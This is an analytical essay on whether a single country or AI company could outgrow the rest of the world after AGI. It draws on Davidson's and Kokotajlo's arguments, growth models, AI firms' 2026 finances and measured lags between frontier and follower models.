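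Davidson gives two ways to pass the threshold. If the United States grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world, as Britain did between 1500 and 1900, its share would rise from 25 to about 73 percent. The same relative growth would raise China's share from 20 to about 67 percent. The other way is an alliance. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent of world output. If Australia, the smallest member, left, the alliance's share would fall to 49 percent.

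A second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and an American government that cut off all trade would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson replies that a country might accept the loss. In a sudden break, output might fall to a third of its former level everywhere, so a leader that had produced more than half of the world's output would still do so. In a gradual break, which he thinks more plausible, the leader would replace its foreign suppliers over time and grow more slowly for a while, but not shrink. If economies double every few weeks by then, the sacrifice would not last long.

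Sudden separation depends on everyone losing the same proportion of output. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output and falls to a third of its former level, while the rest of the world falls only to half. Both sides then produce the same amount, and the leader has lost its majority. Recovery also takes longer at lower growth rates. If its output doubled every year, the leader would need about 19 months to regain its former level. Gradual separation avoids the shock, but it gives other countries more time to learn from the leader's products.

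A country might also refuse to join a bloc for fear of the precedent. If a bloc with just over half of world output can outgrow the rest, members with just over half of the bloc's output can later do the same to their partners. Davidson replies that people sometimes take such risks, as coup plotters do despite fearing one another, and that AI might let the members of a bloc make promises they can't break. He puts more weight on ideology, which could hold a bloc of democracies together, and on government, which could stop part of a single country from breaking away.

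The reply about government doesn't work for an alliance, because an alliance has no government over its members. In the six-member bloc above, the United States has just under half of the output, and together with Australia it would have a majority. The other allies would have good reason to ask what happens after the authoritarian countries have fallen behind.

### Diffusion, and Kokotajlo's case for a small country

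Davidson considers diffusion the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. The leader has to make discoveries that everyone else can then copy, sometimes from very little information. For example, a chart in OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made it much easier for others to build similar systems.

A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop its companies from selling abroad. Each sale makes the country richer, but it also lets foreigners learn how the product works without paying extra for that knowledge. The incentive to sell would be strong, because AGI supplies thinking, while most of the workers, factories and raw materials it could be combined with are in other countries.

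For example, an American AI system might direct workers in a German factory that builds robots. If several American companies competed for the contract, the German owner might keep most of the profit. The robots would be in Germany, where they would build the next generation.

For this reason Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. A small group that had seized power in a coup might make that effort, using obedient AI systems to control the economy. He considers it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. This weakens the claim that dominance could come without aggression, because a government that expected export controls to make its country economically irrelevant would probably treat them as a hostile act.

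Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI Impacts post on soft takeoff, disagrees in the comments under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. He thinks even a small nation could do it with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. If the leader progressed at 100 times the normal rate, foreign engineers working at human speed would still need months to reverse-engineer its products, which would be obsolete by then. Spying would also become harder, because the secrets would be with AI systems in a data centre rather than with thousands of employees.

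Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too. If China were six months behind the United States, European companies could use Chinese systems to work out how American products were made. Kokotajlo replied that six months is an enormous gap during an intelligence explosion. Davidson largely accepted this, estimating that such a gap might be like the leader having a thousand times as many researchers, each smarter and thinking four times as fast. But he expects rapid software progress to end eventually. The followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and they could still catch up if the expansion of factories and robots took many more years.

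The disagreement is therefore about how fast physical industry can grow in the months before others have comparable AI. A country with 1 percent of world output has to grow 99-fold to match everyone else, even if everyone else doesn't grow at all. To do this in six months, it has to double its output about every four weeks. If its output doubled once a year, it would have 1.4 percent of world output after six months.

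Kokotajlo counts only output that is useful for further growth, so a small country with very advanced robots could pass half of world output by his measure before it did so in GDP. He also accepts that the size of the rival matters. In his first example, Israel had 5 percent of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much. He withdrew the example because the United States would catch up quickly.

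### The dispute over explosive growth

Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much, though Agrawal, McHale and Oettl write that economics is far from a consensus. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares scenarios that range from an extra 0.12 percent a year, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to Aschenbrenner's 30 percent a year or more. The estimates differ partly because the low ones concern systems much weaker than AGI.

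The most detailed recent case for very fast growth is *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder starts from US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that robots and chips replace all workers and that nobody invents anything new, then calculates how fast such an economy could reproduce itself. Its physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no one to run them. An automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. *The industrial explosion* gives a similar estimate, that robot factories could at first replicate themselves about once a year.

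Binder's result doesn't establish Davidson's conclusion. With technology held fixed, large and small economies double at the same rate, so only a head start gives an advantage. A two-year head start means four times the production, but only once the automated economy is running, and in Binder's model the first doubling of electricity generation takes about four years. A large economy can pull away from a small one only if technology keeps improving, and improves faster where output is larger.

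As with the RAND model, the main reason for doubt is that some essential work may stay with people. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links and calculate how much they hold back output. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs, total output rises by the factor

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is again the degree of substitution, this time between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 percent. They put all cognitive work that a person could do remotely at about a third of the economy, and infinite productivity there would raise output by less than a fifth. The result depends heavily on σ. At 0.75, the same change would more than triple output.

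These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving relative to people at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. These numbers are preliminary, and both scenarios extrapolate from past rates of improvement. Someone who expects AGI to take over nearly every task within a few years could accept the model but reject both rates of automation.

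Much therefore depends on the last few tasks. If people must always do 5 percent of the work, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent multiplies output by only about 3.6 when σ is 0.3. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, about 0.5 percent a year. In nearly the same case, Binder finds that output could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because he moves displaced workers into the remaining tasks. The formula behind the 3.6 holds the amount of human work on those tasks fixed.

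Growth reaches a limit in both calculations. Binder expects AI to take over the last tasks before the economy has grown twentyfold, which would take a little over four years if the economy doubled every year. If he is wrong, each country's long-run output would again depend on how many people it had for the remaining work, and a small country could not outgrow a large one unless its people were far better at that work.

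Some of these tasks may be physical. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), human labour remains necessary even with unlimited computing power if there is at least one essential physical task that machines can't do at any cost. Rewiring an old building, one of Jones and Tonetti's examples, might be such a task for several decades. Binder replies that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, so robots have been limited by a lack of competent control, which AGI would supply.

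Raw materials may run short as well. Binder thinks shortages would slow growth without stopping it, because mining is only about 1 percent of output and even a large rise in its costs would matter little. He makes an exception for oil, and estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. But a reader of his more technical essay, *The AI industrial explosion*, calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Electronics manufacturers would use less gold as its price rose, but mining's share of output may not stay small once the good deposits are gone.

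Davidson's acceleration also depends on research, where the evidence is divided. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth explodes if the feedback from better technology and higher output outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research, with 5 percent automation elsewhere, leads to unlimited growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this if automation advances quickly enough.

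Benjamin Jones (2025) gives more weight to bottlenecks. In his model, AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how well it performs them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds the condition that, for AI research itself, AI must keep getting cheaper to run. Otherwise the number of automated researchers stays fixed, which can't sustain even exponential progress.

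Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, raises a different problem. Two research teams that do the same work produce one discovery, so extra researchers help only if the work can be divided among them. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try one change before they can design the next. Better tools raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, but perhaps not fast enough. In the least favourable of Trammell's three cases, automated research speeds up growth, but growth doesn't accelerate indefinitely. Countries would then keep their relative sizes, and Davidson's mechanism would not work. Trammell says that economists have barely studied which case is correct.

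In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections and concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Newer work supports the same judgement. It gives stronger reasons to expect that full automation would make growth much faster, which Trammell and Korinek also find when only production is automated. It gives much weaker reasons to expect that growth would keep accelerating, as a large country would need it to do to outgrow the rest of the world.

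### Unclaimed resources

If growth eventually stops, a lead in technology fades, because other countries catch up once the leader reaches the limits of what technology can do. Output then depends again on who has the land, energy and materials. Davidson's second argument is that the leader could stay ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet, such as the high seas and, above all, sunlight in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that could capture the rest might produce a billion times as much, if it had enough raw materials.

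A temporary lead in technology could become a permanent lead in output if countries claim resources in space. Suppose better technology gives the leader 90 percent of world output, although it has only a quarter of the Earth's resources. If everyone stays on Earth, the others eventually match its technology, and its share falls back towards a quarter. But if countries divide the solar system in proportion to their output at the time, the leader gets 90 percent of it. Because the Earth's resources are tiny by comparison, the leader still has about 90 percent of output after the others catch up.

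The same example shows why space need not create dominance. A country with 60 percent of world output that takes 60 percent of the new resources keeps the same share. To get from 60 percent to 99, it would need a first-mover advantage, such as being able to occupy the best positions and keep everyone else out. Other countries could anticipate this and would have good reason to resist while they still produced 40 percent of world output. The leader might try to reassure them with a binding promise to respect their sovereignty. Davidson leaves open whether the first country to arrive could take all the new resources.

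The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming any part of outer space as national territory, so a country that took most of the solar system would probably violate international law even if it harmed no one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends early work on a legal framework for property in space, before these resources become valuable. The leader would need such rules or force to keep what it took, because countries that later matched its technology could reach the same places and dispute its claims. By then, the leader would have most of the solar system's energy to use in defending those claims.

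## Whether one company could do the same

A company would start from a much smaller economic base than a country, since no company today produces even 1 percent of world output. Davidson concludes in an appendix to his Forethought essay that a company could plausibly do the same, but that this is unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Then, before anyone caught up, it would have to acquire more physical capital (factories, machines, robots, power stations) than the rest of the world combined.

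The monopoly alone would not be enough. It would give the company almost all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality, but somebody would still have to build the things the company designed, such as turbines to generate electricity.

A company does have one advantage over a country, since it can limit diffusion more easily. A monopolist can refuse any sale from which its customers would learn too much, and it has no other firms to restrain.

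### From $1 trillion to $400 trillion

Davidson puts the productive physical capital in the rest of the world at about $400 trillion. A company spending $1 trillion a year, which is more than the US government spends on physical capital, would need two centuries to buy half of that, so it would instead have to build machines that build more machines.

He supposes, generously, that the company acquires $1 trillion of such capital and then has nine months before a competitor matches its AI. If the capital doubles every month, nine doublings give $1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else has. The result depends heavily on the doubling time.

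| Starting capital | Remaining lead | Doubling time | Capital when the lead ends | Compared with $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 1 month | $512 trillion | 128% |
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 2 months | $23 trillion | 6% |
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 12 months | $1.7 trillion | 0.4% |
| $0.25 trillion | 6 months | 1 month | $16 trillion | 4% |

Davidson himself estimates that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI, which is close to Binder's figure for an automated economy. Growing from $1 trillion to $400 trillion takes 8.6 doublings, so at that rate the company would need 8.6 years even if everyone else did not grow. Capital could double less than once a month at first if growth then sped up. If the pace of growth doubled with every three doublings of capital, the first doubling could take about 2.4 months and the company would still reach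 $400 trillion in nine months.

Manufacturers learn by making things, so the company has to finish before the others catch up in AI. If the others get equally good AI while they still own more factories, they will build more machines in their next doubling than the company has ever built, and learn more from them. They will then have more and better capital, and the company will stay behind. This assumes that experience matters more than intelligence. A company with much smarter AI might learn more from each machine, and it would have gone through several generations of machines while the others made one large batch.

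Davidson's scenario originally began when the company reached AGI. In a later edit, he moved the start to the end of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms, without needing more chips, until the gains run out. By then the company would have far better AI than when it first reached AGI and would have had longer to experiment with robots. Those conditions make monthly doubling less far-fetched, which is why Davidson calls the scenario more plausible in the edit.

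Davidson has since become less generous about the other assumptions. He thinks the most plausible version has a lead of about six months and about $250 billion of starting capital, which doubles monthly at first and then faster. If it kept doubling monthly, the company would reach the $16 trillion in the last row of the table. To reach $400 trillion in six months, the capital would have to double every 17 days on average. On the economics alone, he would still bet against the company succeeding.

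The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* gives a more general reason to doubt explosive growth. Once machines replace all workers, output depends only on capital, and the models that predict explosive growth are very sensitive to the exponent α on capital. Diminishing returns eventually slow growth if α is even slightly below 1, whereas output accelerates toward infinity if α is slightly above 1.

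This is a good objection to forecasts of endless growth, but the company needs to expand only 400-fold. With α at 0.95, the growth rate of capital would fall by about a quarter over that range. With α at 0.8, it would fall by 70 percent, too much for the company to keep to its timetable.

### Getting and keeping a monopoly

In Davidson's account, the company gets ahead by automating AI research first. It then keeps its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, which its better algorithms help it afford. If an hour on a chip produces work worth $3 to a competitor and $6 to the company, the company can offer $4 for that hour, and the competitor can't match it without losing money. More impressive demonstrations would also attract investors. Davidson adds that the company might lobby for regulation that favours it, or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks.

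Buying chips in a hurry is expensive, however, because long contracts already cover much of the supply. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made an operating loss of $567 million between July and September 2026. The company attributed the loss mainly to renting computing power on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than under its multi-year deals. A firm that tried to rent nearly all the chips at once would push prices up further, and chip owners would take part of its gains.

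Returns to scale also favour a single large seller. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million to train but only a few cents per query to run. When most of the cost comes before the first sale, the firm with the most customers can charge the least. If two companies each spend $10 billion on a model, the one with 100 million customers has to recover $100 per customer, while the one with 10 million has to recover $1,000.

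So far this has not produced a monopoly. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which Nolan reads as a possible sign of competition. The technical lead has also passed between companies often. Running costs are no longer small. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, in the first nine months of 2026. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 57 percent of revenue. This includes training as well as serving customers, so it doesn't show how much each extra query costs.

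A leader might also stop selling its best model. Stix and colleagues argue that a company that replaced hundreds of researchers with AI equivalent to tens of millions might gain more by using its AI than by renting it out. They add that keeping the system private would stop competitors from using it to catch up. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and finished Voice Engine more than a year before the public could use it. These delays show that a company can keep a strong system to itself for a while, although OpenAI was doing safety research during the second.

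Money is the obstacle to withholding, because a company that sells nothing has to rely on investors. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that plans no product before superintelligence, intends to do this. Investors have been willing to provide large sums. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), Anthropic raised over $107 billion in November 2026, including a private placement. It already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Together, these sums roughly match the $250 billion in Davidson's revised scenario, although Anthropic has promised far more than that to its computing suppliers.

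But its investors have reasons not to want a monopoly. The buyers in the private placement included the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and TSMC, which would have little bargaining power against a single customer, and Google, which develops rival models. Competitors can raise money too. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in new equity and that SpaceX had agreed to a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers.

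Antitrust law is a weaker barrier than it might seem. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 allows a company to have a monopoly unless it gained or kept it by shutting out competitors, for example through contracts that stop a chipmaker from supplying anyone else. A company that was alone at the frontier because its research went faster would not have broken the law. It could probably also withhold its best model legally, since American courts rarely force a company to sell to its rivals.

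The law is also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. The judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly and decided on remedies in September 2025, nearly five years after the suit began. In Davidson's scenario, the contest is over in nine months. Courts can issue temporary orders sooner, and the government can challenge a large merger before it closes. Antitrust law could therefore stop the company from buying up chipmakers and robot manufacturers, but it would do much less to stop the company from building its own factories.

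### Growing through trade

Kokotajlo thinks a company could outgrow the rest of the world by trading with it. In his scenario, the company's AI develops two kinds of product. The company sells the first kind for cash, which it spends on raw materials and human labour. It uses these to build the second kind, which is new industrial technology that can expand without outside help. The company keeps its best AI and machines and sells the second-best, which still satisfy customers because everyone else's products are much worse. Once its own industry is large enough, it no longer needs the cash.

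This answers the problem of lost revenue, since the company can withhold its best system and still have something to sell. It also means that even rich customers can't buy the technology that would let them compete.

Davidson's main reply is that the leader would need other companies. ASML built its factories with many years' worth of its suppliers' output, and much of its knowledge exists only in its employees' heads or on computers with no internet connection. If the leader offered poor terms, ASML could wait six months and deal with the next company to reach the same level of AI. It might therefore keep a large part of the profit, and so might many other suppliers.

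Kokotajlo answers that the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff, or outbid it for parts and build its own machines in under six months. Davidson expects this would take longer. He thinks Kokotajlo's best argument is that the leader might use sabotage to keep everyone else from getting superintelligence for years, which would leave ASML with nobody else to wait for.

In the extreme case, a company's superintelligent systems could design and build something like self-replicating nanotechnology within three months. Kokotajlo and Davidson both put the chance of this above 5 percent, and Kokotajlo puts it below half.

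### What AI companies earn and own

Anthropic and OpenAI are growing very fast, but they are still tiny compared with a national economy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic had unaudited revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $68 billion a year at that rate. OpenAI's annualised revenue, also unaudited, was about $50 billion in September, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. Investors had earlier estimated $70 billion by applying Anthropic's method of calculation to OpenAI.

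American output is roughly $30 trillion a year and world output is roughly $120 trillion. Anthropic's annualised revenue therefore equals about 0.2 percent of American output, and the two companies' combined revenue equals about 0.1 percent of world output.

Even these percentages are too high, because they are based on revenue rather than output. A country's output is the sum of value added, which for a company is its sales minus what it buys from other companies. A bakery that buys flour for $60 and sells the bread for $100 adds $40. If Anthropic bought all of its computing power from others, its value added in the first nine months of 2026 was at most about $14 billion, on revenue of $33.2 billion. At an annual rate, that is 0.06 percent of American output. The estimate is rough, because the company also buys other things and may own some of its equipment.

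OpenAI is a more extreme case. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which is more than OpenAI's entire revenue. By the simple measure, OpenAI's value added was negative, although national accountants would count some of its spending on new models as investment.

A company with a low share of output today could still have a high one later. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, and at that pace its revenue would equal present American output in about four years. But growth in the previous quarter was 144 percent, so the pace is changing quickly. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports the company's estimate that knowledge workers worldwide did work worth $40 trillion in 2025. Anthropic's current revenue is less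 than 0.2 percent of that.

Anthropic's spending plans are much closer to the scale of Davidson's scenario. The company has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, and EconoTimes reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments outside that total. Together, these amounts exceed the $1 trillion that Davidson's company starts with. But the payments are spread over years, and many of them are to use equipment that others own.

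At present, a developer that began to pull ahead of everyone else would be relying on computers that its rivals could take back. Inter Capital's *Meet the Father of Claude* reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models, $1.25 billion a month to use Colossus and Colossus II, two of the largest computing clusters in the world. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Amazon and Google are also major suppliers of Anthropic's computing power.

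Anthropic is nevertheless pursuing the first part of Davidson's scenario. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. In his reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The company states that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September, though writing code is only part of research.

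### The state's power to intervene

Every factory the company builds stands on some government's territory, so the company needs building permits, a grid connection and courts that enforce its contracts. A government able to tax or seize the company would have strong reasons to do so, because a company with that much industry could also produce weapons. Christiano's point about rich firms losing their assets to force applies especially here, since the company would be seeking more industrial capacity than all the world's states combined.

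A short interruption might be enough to keep the company from overtaking the rest of the world. In Davidson's calculation, the company passes $400 trillion only in the ninth month. If a court order or a power cut stopped it for one month, it would have $256 trillion when its lead ended, which is less than the rest of the world has. The government would also have plenty of warning, since after six months the company would own $64 trillion of capital, about twice what the United States produces in a year. Spreading the factories over many countries would protect the company from any one government, but more governments could then interfere with it.

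The company could try to make intervention too damaging for the government to attempt. Davidson expects it to lobby hard, warn that any disruption would hurt the economy, and encourage the government to rely on its services. If hospitals, tax offices and the electricity grid all ran on its AI, shutting the company down would stop them the same day. Seizing the company might not help if its AI obeyed only its executives, because the government would then control the buildings and chips but not the AI that does the work.

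How much protection this gives depends on whether the government needs the best AI or only adequate AI. A tax office could probably manage with a competitor's older model, and a government that had kept a second supplier could switch. An army facing a foreign power with advanced AI might have no acceptable substitute. Such dependence also takes time to build, and most of it would have to exist before the nine months began.

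A government might prefer to ally with the company. Stix and colleagues note that AI developers may merge with future government projects or come under partial state control. The company would gain land, electricity, relief from antitrust suits and protection abroad, and the government would gain the industry it would otherwise have feared. Governments already buy from AI companies and bargain with them, so an alliance could build on existing relationships.

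This reply is stronger than the argument from dependence, but it describes a country outgrowing the rest of the world with a company as its partner, under the conditions Davidson sets for countries. With the government's help, the company could draw on a whole country's factories and workers and would no longer have to grow 400-fold from its own capital.

The terms of the partnership would then matter more than the company's size, and a few people might set them. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of share will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely, although The Korea Times reports that its chief executive and six co-founders together own only about 10 percent of it.

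## How fast rivals catch up

In Davidson's scenarios, a company has nine months before a competitor matches its AI, and a leading country must keep its discoveries from spreading abroad while its economy grows. Both plans fail if technology spreads to rivals quickly. It can spread through several channels, some of which a leader can block much more easily than others.

### How the technology gets out

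The easiest way for rivals to catch up is to use published ideas. Researchers read one another's papers, and sometimes just hearing that something works helps them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that measures AI progress, compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners attempted with more confidence once someone had done it. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several other developers had their own reasoning models within months, and some needed several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

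A follower can also ask the leader's model a large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress comes from distillation.

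Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, works best between models of similar size. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition exam. A model nearly as large scored 72.6 percent after being distilled from R1, but one about a twenty-fifth of the size scored 28.9 percent. Distilled models may also do well on familiar tests but worse on everything else. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower get several times as much out of its computing power, which would not make up for having a tenth as much as the leader.

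Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. This can help a follower catch up, but people also move to the leader, which can usually pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

Spies can steal ideas or a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Someone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying for the research. A rival that steals the weights catches up with that model at once but doesn't learn how to build the next one.

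Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download the model, change it and run it, and the developer can't take it back. The leading companies keep their best models closed, so open weights mostly spread the technology of the runners-up. Companies also change their minds about openness. Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving the other way.

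Hardware is harder to copy. An engineer who takes apart an advanced chip can learn how its parts fit together, but making one requires ASML's lithography machines and hundreds of other specialised tools. A follower may do better to build a substitute. DeepSeek, for example, is adapting its software to Huawei's chips to rely less on Nvidia's.

Finally, a leader may send its technology abroad because the factories, workers or power stations it needs are there, as with the German robot factory in Davidson's example. *AI’s Economic Winners*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that American firms increasingly look overseas for places to build data centres. OpenAI and Microsoft are partners in a very large one in Abu Dhabi. A host government can tax a data centre, inspect it or turn off its power, though hosting one doesn't teach the government how to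 design a model.

### The measured leads

No AI model now keeps the lead for long. Epoch AI combines more than 50 AI tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

This count understates how secure the leading companies were, because any increase in score counts as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error or the new model comes from the same company. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98. By the same scores, OpenAI held first place from April to November 2025 with four successive models. That seven-month lead is much longer than seven weeks, but shorter than the nine months in Davidson's scenario.

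The gap between countries is wider than the gap between the leading companies. Epoch AI finds that every model to reach the top of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

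Most of the best Chinese models have open weights, so comparisons of open and closed models largely overlap with comparisons of Chinese and American ones. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. But 8 points may represent more than four months of progress. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, differ by about that much. Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points takes about seven months.

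Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models trail closed ones in hacking ability, a gap that gives defenders time to prepare. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. By October, however, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's own cyber index.

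| Comparison | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, since 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | about 8 | CAISI |
| Open and closed models, since January 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models on cyber tasks, June 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Open and closed models on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

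By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). But a small percentage gap can correspond to a long lag. On Epoch AI's index, 8 points is only about 5 percent of the top score.

The usual tests may also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests, which a developer can prepare for, with results on private ones. It finds that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But private testers often run open models through outside companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies may run the models badly, so part of the extra gap may not be real.

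The lag may have grown since the summer. In September, Mozilla placed Chinese models three to six months behind, and in late November Tom's Hardware reported that they could fall as much as nine months behind. That forecast rests mostly on restrictions whose full effect has not yet appeared. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also describes how the gap tends to move in cycles, because a closed developer makes an advance and the others then need time to work out how to copy it.

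### What a few months are worth

A lag of four months sounds short, but its importance depends on how much AI improves in four months. If the capability in question doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the leader has

2^(L/D)

times as much of it. Capability could mean, for example, the amount of research that a company's AI systems can do in a day.

| Doubling time | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 14-month lag |
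|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2.2 times | 5 times |
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times | 16,384 times |

A follower that stays exactly four months behind can still fall from nearly two-thirds of the leader's capability to one-sixteenth of it as progress speeds up. Doubling the lag squares that fraction, so anything that slows copying matters much more when progress is fast.

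In a 2019 post for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive lead even if AI improves gradually, because gradual progress can still be very fast. Many people had assumed that such a lead required a sudden jump, since with gradual progress everyone would arrive at about the same time. But if technology improves ten times as fast as it used to, a three-year lead covers as much ground as a thirty-year lead once did, and a country with technology thirty years ahead of its rivals' could probably defeat them.

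This requires the lag to stay roughly the same length while progress speeds up. Some parts of copying take a fixed amount of time. Epoch AI points out that even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. If capability doubled every month, the follower would finish with one-eighth of the capability the leader had by then. Other parts of copying are mental work, such as figuring out how a product was made, and the follower's own AI can speed those up. If the lag and the doubling time both fall by half, the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's stays the same.

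Experience so far gives Kokotajlo some support. Epoch AI's measure of the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A seven-month lag equals a gap of about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one. Chinese models are still six or seven months behind, so faster progress doesn't seem to have shortened the lag much. AISI's results on hacking are evidence against this, because the lag there shrank between 2025 and mid-2026.

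Lags are also ambiguous when the pace changes. A lag can mean how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, or how long the follower will take to reach where the leader is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the size of the lag depends on how it is defined, and that companies release models too irregularly for an exact comparison.

Suppose that two companies' capabilities double every six months and that the leader is six months ahead. Automated research then cuts the leader's doubling time to three months, while the follower's stays at six. A year later, the leader has eight times the follower's capability. The follower is where the leader was nine months ago, but at its own pace it will need another 18 months to reach the leader's present level. Most published lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present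 level, so they would be slow to reveal that a leader was pulling away.

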